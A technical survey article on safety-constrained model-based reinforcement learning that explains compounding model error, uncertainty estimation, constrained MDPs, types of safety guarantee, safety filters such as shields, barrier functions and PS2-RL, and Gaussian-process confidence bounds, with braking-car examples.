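# Safety-constrained model-based reinforcement learning: empirical risk reduction and provable guarantees

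## Learned models, unsafe states and kinds of safety claim

Safety-constrained model-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns by trial and error while avoiding states its designers have declared unsafe. The agent builds a model that predicts the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to earn reward and avoid failure. Typical applications are robots, vehicles and industrial plants, where one bad trial can injure a person or destroy the equipment, so the agent must learn about collisions without causing them.

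### The decision problem and the learning loop

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent observes a state s, such as the position and speed of a car, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a and not on how the agent got there, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average, over everything random in the environment, of

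r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A model-free algorithm improves its policy directly from experience, without predicting the next state. A model-based algorithm also fits a dynamics model, usually a neural network trained on recorded triples of state, action and next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) introduces SMBPO, an algorithm designed for safety that follows the common model-based pattern. The agent acts in the environment for one episode and stores the resulting data. The algorithm refits the dynamics model on all the data so far, then generates imagined rollouts, which are trajectories simulated by the model from stored states. It improves the policy on a mixture of real and imagined data before the next episode.

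*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four uses of imagined rollouts: producing extra training data for a model-free learner (as SMBPO does), planning each action just before taking it, computing gradients of the return through the model, and improving the estimates of long-run value that learning relies on.

Thomas and colleagues point out that engineers often know in advance which states count as violations, and that a model lets the agent anticipate violations, whereas model-free algorithms typically have to experience some first. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) likewise notes that methods that estimate danger purely from experience need repeated visits to the states they should avoid, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes. A model can do better only if it has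 learned the relevant part of the dynamics from harmless data, and meeting that condition is much of the difficulty of the field.

### Why long predictions go wrong

To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds the model's prediction back into the model as the next input. Suppose that one prediction, made from a correct state, is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that two inputs a distance x apart give predictions at most Lx apart; L is the model's Lipschitz constant. After one step the error is at most ε. On the second step the model starts from a slightly wrong state, so the old error can grow to Lε, and a fresh error of ε comes on top. After k steps the bound, in the form given by Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, is

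ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If ε is 1 cm and L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 cm, however long the rollout. If L is 1, it reaches 50 cm after 50 steps. If L is 1.1, it is 16 cm after 10 steps and more than 11 m after 50. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics shrink differences between states.

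This is an upper limit, and actual rollouts may stay well within it. The weak point is ε, because the one-step bound has to hold at every state the real system would visit under the policy, and an improved policy reaches states with little training data. Optimisation adds to the problem because a search for high predicted return tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates. The textbook calls this model exploitation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in learned environment models, lists model exploitation and accumulated error among the reasons why predictive accuracy alone does not establish safe behaviour. It gives the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and plans a route through the obstacle. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that physical contact makes long rollouts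 brittle, even when the model is accurate locally, because the dynamics change abruptly.

The most common remedy is to keep rollouts short. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and settled on 10. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps by cutting each one off where the model's uncertainty became too high. Song and colleagues instead predict a whole block of future states in a single call, which removes the feedback loop, although the model must still predict the last state in the block accurately.

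### Two kinds of uncertainty

Cutting off a rollout where the model is uncertain requires a measure of uncertainty, which can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. If a road has scattered patches of ice, identical braking gives different stopping distances, however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. An agent that has never braked hard has no data on how well its brakes work under hard braking, and a few test stops would provide it.

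An ensemble is the standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with neural networks. Several networks train on the same data but turn out differently because each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Each network outputs an average next state and a variance. The variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. Ni and colleagues show this in a toy problem with two slot machines and a dataset covering only one of them. The networks' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen machine as for the familiar one.

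The most widely used rollout scheme, as Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it, confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. It draws the model's parameters at random at each step, which adds uncertainty about the model to the trajectory as if it were noise in the environment. The simulated trajectories therefore spread out more than real ones, and after some steps the data become unfit for training a policy.

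A Gaussian process measures epistemic uncertainty in a more principled way. It is a statistical model of an unknown function that supplies a prediction and an error bar at every point. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a number expressing how strongly the function's value at z should inform a guess about its value at z′. With one measurement at z₁ and measurement noise of variance σ², the remaining variance at z is

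k(z, z) − k(z₁, z)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²).

Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.01. One measurement then reduces the variance to about 0.01 at the measured point and to about 0.75 where the kernel value is 0.5, and leaves it at 1 where the kernel value is 0. The error bars depend on where the agent has been and on the chosen kernel, not on the measured value, so a badly chosen kernel can produce narrow error bars around a wrong prediction.

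Proofs of safety rely on the model being calibrated. Thomas and colleagues call a model calibrated if, for every state and action, the set of next states it predicts contains the true one. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics, a Gaussian process's error bars can be converted into confidence bounds that hold for all states and actions at once with a stated probability. No comparable theorem covers an ordinary ensemble, whose members can all agree and still be wrong.

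### Unsafe, irrecoverable and safe states

A state is unsafe if the designer has declared it a failure, such as the robot having fallen or the car having hit the wall. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every course of action from it leads to an unsafe state. A safe state is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable. The designer can usually specify the unsafe states, but which states are irrecoverable depends on the dynamics, which the agent does not know at the start.

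A car driving at a wall shows the difference. At speed v, with braking deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 5 m/s². A car 8 m from the wall at that speed has touched nothing and its sensors detect nothing wrong, but it is already in an irrecoverable state because, even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s.

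Suppose the agent simulates in steps of a tenth of a second. A five-step rollout from 8 m covers half a second, in which the car travels at most 5 m if it does not accelerate, so the rollout contains no collision. The agent has to look twelve steps ahead to discover that even full braking fails. From just under 10 m, the crash happens after nearly two seconds, or about twenty steps. Thomas and colleagues assume in their theory that there is a fixed number of steps within which every irrecoverable state leads to failure, whatever the agent does. The rollout should be at least that long, but prediction error can grow with every additional step.

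Uncertainty about the brakes moves the boundary. If the deceleration may be only 4 m/s², the car may need 12.5 m to stop. At 11 m from the wall, whether it can still stop in time depends on a deceleration the agent has not yet measured. Planning on the midpoint of 4.5 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 11.1 m, and a car that starts braking there hits the wall at more than 3 m/s if the true figure is 4. Pessimism means requiring the constraint to hold for every deceleration the data still allow, so the car brakes 12.5 m from the wall. If the true deceleration is 5 m/s², it stops 2.5 m short of the wall.

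Authors use terms differently, so claims that look alike can differ in meaning. Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable states "unsafe", as well as outright violations. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead call every state short of failure safe, including that of the car at 8 m, and reserve "viable" for states from which some policy can keep the system out of failure. Because the noise in their environments is unbounded, no policy can guarantee this with certainty or forever, so they define a state as viable if some policy can avoid failure for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

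### Risk, cost and the constrained MDP

When outcomes are random, a natural measure of safety is a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that an agent starting there and following the policy ever enters an error state (their name for an unsafe state). Risk therefore depends on both the state and the policy. A car 50 m from the wall has risk 0 under a policy that brakes in time and risk 1 under a policy that never brakes. At 8 m, with the brakes described earlier, the risk is 1 under every policy.

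Geibel and Wysotzki separate risk from return by having the agent maximise return among policies whose risk stays below a threshold. They object to discouraging failure with a large negative reward because the designer then does not know how large the remaining risk is. They also find it inappropriate to combine the harm from an exploding chemical plant, with lives at stake, and the plant's yield in a single sum. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical reason for the separation. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Designers cannot calculate the right penalty from a safety requirement in advance.

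Ray and colleagues proposed the constrained MDP as the standard formalism. Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent solves

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes and d is the budget. In robot navigation, to take the example in *ActSafe* (2024), the cost can be 1 for each collision with an obstacle.

Risk fits this scheme exactly. Suppose an error state ends the episode and has a cost of 1, while every other step has a cost of 0. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki prove the equality this way. It holds only because failure ends the episode and has a cost of exactly 1, and many benchmarks meet neither condition.

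### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

A constraint can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy used during training. An agent that hits a wall forty times, then learns the stopping distance and never hits it again, has a safe final policy but was unsafe during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the final policy's reward and constraint satisfaction, and separately measuring the average cost over the whole of training.

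Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the stricter requirement as a budget that the policy must meet in every episode n = 0, 1, 2, …, even though the agent does not know the true dynamics. They observe that many algorithms for constrained MDPs satisfy the budget only once learning has converged. That can be a deliberate choice, as in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), which aims for zero violations by the deployed policy and assumes that training happens in a simulator, where crashes are harmless. Safety during training is harder to achieve because the agent must choose its first policies before it has the data to show that they are safe. It matters most when no good simulator exists and the agent has to learn on the real machine.

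### Four kinds of safety claim

Published results differ in what they assert as much as in how well the methods work. From weakest to strongest, the claims are these.

| Claim | Form | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure count | m failures in n episodes | No collisions in 1,000 approaches |
| Bound on expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ d | At most 0.01 collisions per approach on average |
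| Bound on failure probability | P(any failure in an episode) ≤ δ | At least 99.9% of approaches end without a collision |
| Safety under every allowed disturbance | No failure for any disturbance in a stated set | No collision for any deceleration of 4 m/s² or more |

A failure count describes only the runs that were counted. Eisele and colleagues, for example, ran their method with ten random starting points and saw at most one failure when balancing a pole on a moving cart. This is a good sign, but inferring anything about the next run requires statistical assumptions about how the runs are related.

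A bound on expected cost covers future episodes, but only on average. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety constraints into three levels (encouraged, satisfied with a given probability, and guaranteed) and put expected-cost budgets in the lowest, alongside simple penalties. If each failure costs 1 and ends the episode, for example, a budget of 0.01 permits failure in 1% of episodes. Over 10,000 training episodes, that allows about 100 failures, and if episodes are independent, an agent that uses its whole budget has a 95% chance of at least one failure within the first 300. The budget also doesn't restrict any single step, so a policy can meet it in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

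Larger cost budgets give even weaker guarantees. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has a standard limit of 25 cost units per episode, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed around expected cumulative budgets of this sort. If every failure costs at least 1, the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected cost (Markov's inequality). A budget of 0.01 therefore limits the probability to 1%, but with a budget of 25 a policy could fail in every episode and remain within the limit. Expected cost also hides severity, since 25 scrapes costing 1 each in every episode average the same as one accident costing 1,000 every 40 episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise expected cost for this reason in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. Some researchers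 instead constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for things like battery use or wear, where a little more cost is tolerable, but set the budget to zero for catastrophes. Because costs are never negative, an average cost of exactly zero means the probability of failure is zero, which turns the weak kind of claim into a strong one. However, the version of their algorithm that runs on benchmarks may not reach exactly zero, because it has only local guarantees of improvement. Their convergence proof covers an idealised version in problems with finitely many states.

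The meaning of a bound on failure probability depends on what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues state theirs separately for each time step. A 99.9% chance of satisfying the constraint at each step leaves a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps, if failures are independent. Vignola and colleagues' probability concerns the learning process. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects meets its expected-cost budget. They state explicitly that this does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within the budget, so the theorem does not bound the chance of a crash.

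Safety under every allowed disturbance must hold on every run. The car that starts braking from 10 m/s with 12.5 m left stops in time on every approach if its deceleration is at least 4 m/s². This claim depends entirely on the set of allowed disturbances. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop, and the proof is still valid but doesn't cover this case.

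## Proofs for a known model: shields and safety filters

A designer who already has a dynamics model and a bound on its error can prove the strongest claim, safety under every allowed disturbance. The usual tool is a safety filter, which checks each action before the machine executes it and replaces any it cannot certify as safe. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that such filters work independently of the policy they supervise. A proof of safety therefore has to cover only the filter, not the neural network that learns the task. The learner can even be model-free, because the filter makes the predictions.

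### How a filter works

Besides the model, the filter needs a backup policy and a terminal set, which is a small set of states known to be safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require the backup policy to keep the system inside the terminal set once it is there, which makes the set invariant. The policy must also bring the system there from surrounding states within a fixed time, without passing through an unsafe state. For the braking car, the backup policy is full braking, and the terminal set contains the states where the car is stopped short of the wall.

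One of the simplest filters of this kind, model predictive shielding, repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the state one time step later.
3. From that predicted state, the filter simulates the backup policy for up to T steps and checks that it reaches the terminal set without meeting an unsafe state.
4. If the check succeeds, the machine executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup action for the current state.

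At 10 m/s, with brakes that achieve at least 4 m/s², the car needs at most 12.5 m to stop. When it is 14 m from the wall, the policy proposes holding its speed for a tenth of a second. That would bring the car to 13 m, where it can still stop in time, so the filter accepts. At 13 m, the same action would bring the car to 12 m, which is too close to guarantee a stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the filter keeps braking, the car stops at least half a metre from the wall.

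### Why the system stays safe

A state is recoverable if the backup policy, started there, reaches the terminal set within T steps without visiting an unsafe state. Suppose the model is exact and the system is in a recoverable state at step t.

If the filter accepts the proposal, it has checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the proposal, the system moves one step along the backup trajectory from the current state. The rest of that trajectory still leads to the terminal set, so the new state is also recoverable. If the system is already in the terminal set, the backup policy keeps it there. The state at step t + 1 is therefore recoverable in every case. By induction, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe.

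The argument uses five premises:

- The initial state is recoverable.
- The model predicts correctly, both for the proposed action and along the backup trajectory.
- The terminal set contains no unsafe state, and the backup policy keeps the system inside it forever.
- The filter observes the true state and finishes its check in time, and the machine executes the action the filter selects.
- The designer's list of unsafe states is complete, and nothing goes wrong between two time steps.

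None of these premises concerns the learning policy, so the guarantee holds throughout training, including the first episode. Too short a horizon T makes the filter overcautious but not unsafe, whereas in the imagined rollouts described earlier, a five-step rollout missed the collision. A filter with a five-step horizon certifies only states from which the car can stop in half a second, which with the weakest allowed brakes means speeds up to 2 m/s.

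When the designer knows the model only up to a bounded disturbance, the check must succeed for every disturbance within the bound. The induction still works because the true next state is always among those the filter has checked. Predictive filters usually account for the disturbances by tightening the constraints, as Schoellig and colleagues describe. A simple version keeps each predicted state away from the unsafe states by at least the largest possible prediction error. If the model amplifies errors, the error bound given earlier can make this margin so large after a few dozen steps that the filter cannot certify anything useful.

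### Four ways to represent the safe set

A discrete shield works on a model with finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced an algorithm that builds the shield automatically from an abstraction of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events. One such requirement, given as an example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that an agent may not choose a certain action three times in a row. To build the shield, the algorithm looks for responses that satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. The guarantee holds for the real system only if the abstraction includes everything that system can do.

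Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis handles continuous states. It starts from the unsafe states and works backwards to find every state from which the system cannot avoid them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, up to numerical error. The computation runs on a grid over the state space. With 100 values per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous state variables.

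A control barrier function avoids the grid. It assigns each state a number b that is at least zero exactly on the set the system should stay in. The filter permits an action only if

b(next state) ≥ b(current state) − α(b(current state)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If b is at least zero now, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the next state is also in the set. For the car, b can be the distance to the wall minus the worst-case stopping distance v²/8. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, b is 7.5 m. With α(r) = 0.1r, it may fall to 6.75 m in the next step. Holding the speed would reduce it to 6.5 m, so the filter slows the car slightly, well before full braking is necessary.

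A valid b is hard to find because, at every state in the set, some action within the actuators' limits must satisfy the inequality. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) lists expert knowledge and sum-of-squares optimisation, a search over polynomials, as ways to obtain one. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the polynomial search also scales poorly with the number of state variables and often yields a set much smaller than the largest possible one.

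At each step, a predictive safety filter plans a trajectory from the current state to a small terminal set and changes the proposed action only as much as the plan requires. This avoids computing the full safe set. Model predictive shielding is a variant that requires less computation because it simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Computation as state variables increase | Safe set |
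|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | Finite abstraction and temporal-logic specification | Number of abstract states grows exponentially if each variable has its own range of values | Depends on the detail of the abstraction |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Dynamics model, disturbance bounds, unsafe states | Grid grows exponentially, before deployment; cheap lookup afterwards | Largest possible, up to numerical error |
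| Control barrier function | Dynamics model and a valid function b | Finding b becomes hard; one inequality per step afterwards | Usually smaller than the largest |
| Predictive safety filter | Dynamics model and a small terminal set with its controller | No grid; a planning problem over T steps before every action | States from which the filter finds a way back |

### Optimal learning under a perfect filter

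Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter restricts what the agent can try without limiting how well the agent can eventually perform. They require the probability of ever failing to be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of safe states in which the agent can stay forever, regardless of randomness in the environment. An action is admissible if every state it can lead to is in Ω*. A perfect filter replaces every inadmissible action with an admissible one and leaves admissible actions unchanged.

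The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, every training episode starts in Ω*, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It also requires technical conditions on the sets and functions involved. Under these assumptions, training never leaves Ω*, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, running that policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best any safe policy can achieve.

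The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the machine executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The best achievable return V then satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the admissible ones. It never takes an inadmissible value, and it takes every admissible value because the filter passes those actions unchanged. The maximum is therefore the same as for an agent that may choose only admissible actions. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has a single bounded solution, so the best returns in the two problems are equal. The restriction to admissible actions excludes no safe policy, since an inadmissible action leads with positive probability to a state outside Ω*, from where no policy can rule out failure.

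The result applies in the limit of learning and does not bound how long the agent takes to reach it. It also depends on Ω*, which becomes impractical to compute beyond about six variables. If a filter keeps the agent in a smaller set, the same argument shows only that the agent can learn the best policy that stays in that set.

Oh and colleagues' experiments therefore used approximations. They tested a simulated two-wheeled car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. The observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, respectively. The researchers first trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates how safe a state is. One filter used only the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted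 the action if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

The simulating filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The filter based on the network's estimate had some violations, but fewer than the two unfiltered baselines, soft actor-critic (a standard model-free algorithm) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO, an algorithm for constrained MDPs). Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns, and on the circling task the simulating filter did significantly better than all the others.

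Even imperfect filters did not lower the return in these two tasks, which supports the theorem's practical implication. The violation counts are less informative about safety on a real machine, because they cover only the training of the task policy, after the fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in simulation. The successful filter also used the simulator itself to make predictions, so its model was exact.

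### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

Yun and colleagues' PS2-RL addresses the filter's dependence on a good backup policy. A simple hand-designed controller is easy to certify but may recover from only a few states. PS2-RL learns a better one and then trains the task policy inside the resulting safe set. It assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which x is the state and the control input u enters linearly.

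The designer first certifies a small base set around an equilibrium, such as level flight, within which a linear controller provably keeps the system. In the first training phase, a policy learns to reach this set from outside it. Its return is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, with β between 0 and 1, and zero if it fails or never arrives. With β = 0.99, arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.90 and after 50 steps 0.61, so the policy learns to arrive quickly as well as safely.

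The learned policy does not need a separate safety proof. The certified states are those from which a simulation of this policy safely reaches the base set within the horizon. If the policy recovers poorly, fewer states are certified, but the proof still holds for those that are.

In the second phase, the task policy trains with an extra final layer that replaces each proposed input with the nearest one satisfying a set of barrier inequalities. These limit how fast the safety margins along the simulated backup trajectory may shrink. The backup action always satisfies the inequalities, so the layer has at least one valid input from any certified state. Every input that satisfies them keeps the system in the certified set. The guarantee therefore holds for any weights of the task network.

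The layer is differentiable, so the task policy can learn to account for the corrections. Yun and colleagues prove that an optimal solution of the second phase is the best policy among those the backup policy certifies. This solution is the best of all safe policies only if the backup policy certifies at least one of the best safe policies. Because the layer checks the inequalities at finitely many moments, safety in continuous time also requires smooth dynamics and a sufficiently fast control rate.

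In both tests, the requested path deliberately broke the safety limit. A simulated vehicle with three state variables had to follow a path swinging 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop reaching 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. Each method was trained ten times, and each trained policy was tested for 1,000 episodes. The errors below are distances from the requested path, averaged over the middle half of the training runs.

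| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
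| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The learned backup policy roughly halved the error in both tasks. In the quadrotor task it could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer from a fully trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe, because the task policy had not learned to avoid the ceiling without it. Model predictive shielding failed in 2.2% of the vehicle episodes despite its proof. The proof was for an idealised filter and did not necessarily cover this implementation, which updated the action only at sampling instants.

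The computation also remained manageable. The amount needed to work out how the backup trajectory responds to changes in its starting state grows as n³ for n state variables, so going from three variables to ten multiplies it by about 37, whereas a grid with 100 values per variable would grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. Training the quadrotor policy took about 13 hours on one GPU, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls to the ceiling constraint increased training time by 12.8%, and all 10,000 test episodes were again safe.

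The 100% figures are limited evidence about real machines because the simulations used the same dynamics that the proof assumed. They show that the implementation worked, and the comparison of errors shows how much the guarantee reduces performance. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware trials to future work.

### Probabilistic shields without a model

When no dynamics model is available, a shield can use a learned estimate of future cost, but its guarantee is weaker. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that works with the expected-cost budgets of constrained MDPs. A neural network critic estimates the lowest expected future cost still achievable after each action. The agent keeps a running risk budget and assigns part of it to each action it might take. If the average assigned risk exceeds the remaining budget, the shield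 mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average back within budget.

A limit on expected cost permits behaviour that a strict shield would forbid. In one small example with a budget of 0.5, the best policy takes a risky action half the time and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, whereas a conventional shield would block that action altogether.

The theorem bounds the expected discounted cost by

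x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget, γ the discount factor for costs, and Δ the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The initial budget must also be large enough for the critic to consider it achievable. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The budgets in the experiments were 5 or 10.

Nobody can measure Δ directly, because that requires knowing the true lowest cost in every state, including dangerous ones the agent has never visited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero as learning proceeds, such as exact tabular learning with sufficient exploration. At the start of training, when the critic has seen little data, the bound can be too loose to exclude anything. They also prove that the shield preserves optimal performance only for deterministic environments.

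The researchers tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. It stayed within its budget throughout on the two speed-limited running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two goal-reaching tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the researchers still count it as unsafe on one, and on the other the average plus the standard deviation exceeded the limit. These are good results for a method without a model, but they concern average cost, not individual episodes.

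### The objection that filters are too cautious

In their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) state a common objection to methods that keep the policy inside a certified subset from the start. These methods need a lot of prior knowledge, and they are generally more conservative than methods that are safe only after convergence, because they can explore only part of the state space.

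PS2-RL still requires prior knowledge, in the form of the full equations of motion or a differentiable simulator. Only some filters are excessively cautious. In the quadrotor experiment, an agent with no filter and a high penalty for violations followed the path more accurately than three of the four filtered methods, but it failed in about ten of 10,000 episodes. PS2-RL with the learned backup policy was safer than the penalised agent and about twice as accurate. In a separate test on the vehicle with a longer horizon, its certified set covered 98% of the largest possible one on the cross-section the researchers examined. The losses in performance in these experiments thus came largely from small certified sets, which better backup policies can enlarge.

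Training with the filter in place also helps, because an agent that learns without it may keep proposing actions that the filter then overrides. When Yun and colleagues added their safety layer only after training, every quadrotor episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. Filtering can also speed up learning by preventing unproductive crashes, as Oh and colleagues found in the circling task. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shielded agents always did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned better.

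Backup-based filters check whether the backup manoeuvre would still succeed after a proposed action. Kim and colleagues identify a design choice that can make these filters too cautious. Suppose a car approaches a level crossing ten seconds before a train arrives. Model predictive shielding checks only the plan of driving on for one more step and then braking. If that plan would leave the car on the tracks, the filter brakes immediately, even though driving on would be safe. A filter called gatekeeper can also plan to switch to the backup later, for example after the car has driven on for three seconds and cleared the crossing. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

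A safety filter needs an extra margin when the dynamics are not known exactly, such as the 2.5 m allowed for weak brakes in the braking car example. A better backup policy or a later switch does not remove this margin. Reducing the car's margin safely requires a tighter bound on its deceleration. Filters built on Gaussian process models derive such a bound from data.

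## Proofs for a learned model: confidence bounds on the dynamics

A safety proof can still hold when a learned model replaces a known one, if the agent has a reliable bound on the learned model's error. Suppose a Gaussian process, fitted to a few gentle stops, predicts that full braking slows the car at 4.8 m/s². If a theorem bounds the error of this prediction at 0.75 m/s², the car has to plan for braking at only 4.05 m/s² and allow 12.4 m to stop from 10 m/s. If more data reduce the bound to 0.15 m/s², 10.8 m is enough.

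An assumption about the smoothness of the true dynamics gives a bound on the Gaussian process's error. The agent accepts only policies that satisfy the constraint under all dynamics within this bound. The true dynamics lie within it with high probability, so the accepted policies are safe in reality with at least that probability.

### Smoothness and the confidence bound

Measurements alone put no limit on an arbitrary function, which could do anything between two measured points. The proofs therefore assume that the true dynamics f* are smooth in a sense that depends on the Gaussian process's kernel. Every kernel generates a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its simplest members are weighted sums of bumps,

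f(z) = a₁k(z₁, z) + a₂k(z₂, z) + …

where z is a state combined with an action, and each bump has the kernel's shape and its own centre. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ is a single number that is large when the function takes large values or varies sharply compared with the kernel. It limits how much the function can change between two inputs:

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(z, z) − 2k(z, z′) + k(z′, z′)).

Suppose the norm is 2 and the kernel value of every input with itself is 1. The outputs for two inputs can then differ by at most 0.4 if their kernel value is 0.98, and by at most 2 if it is 0.5. If the kernel is continuous, its RKHS contains no functions with sudden jumps, so the assumption fails for a tyre that abruptly loses its grip.

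Vignola and colleagues assume that the designer has a prior model of the dynamics, for instance from a simulator. The designer must also know a number B that is at least as large as the RKHS norm of the prior model's error in each state variable. This is a demanding requirement, because no sensor measures B. After n episodes of T steps, the Gaussian process supplies a prediction μₙ(z) and a standard deviation σₙ(z) for each state variable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

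|μₙ(z) − f*(z)| ≤ βₙσₙ(z), where βₙ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(D/δ))).

D is the number of state variables, and γ is the maximum information gain, the most the agent could learn about the function from nT measurements at any choice of inputs. It is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/η²), where K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs and η is the standard deviation of the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a kernel value of 1, a single measurement gives an information gain of 2.3. A second measurement at the same input adds only 0.3, while one at an unrelated input adds another 2.3.

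The bound holds for all inputs, all state variables and all episodes at once, which makes it much wider than an ordinary error bar. With B = 2, four state variables, δ = 0.05 and γ = 10, β is about 7.5, whereas a 95% interval at a single point uses about two standard deviations. If γ rises to 100, β is about 16.5, so extra data tighten the bound only where they reduce σ faster than they increase β.

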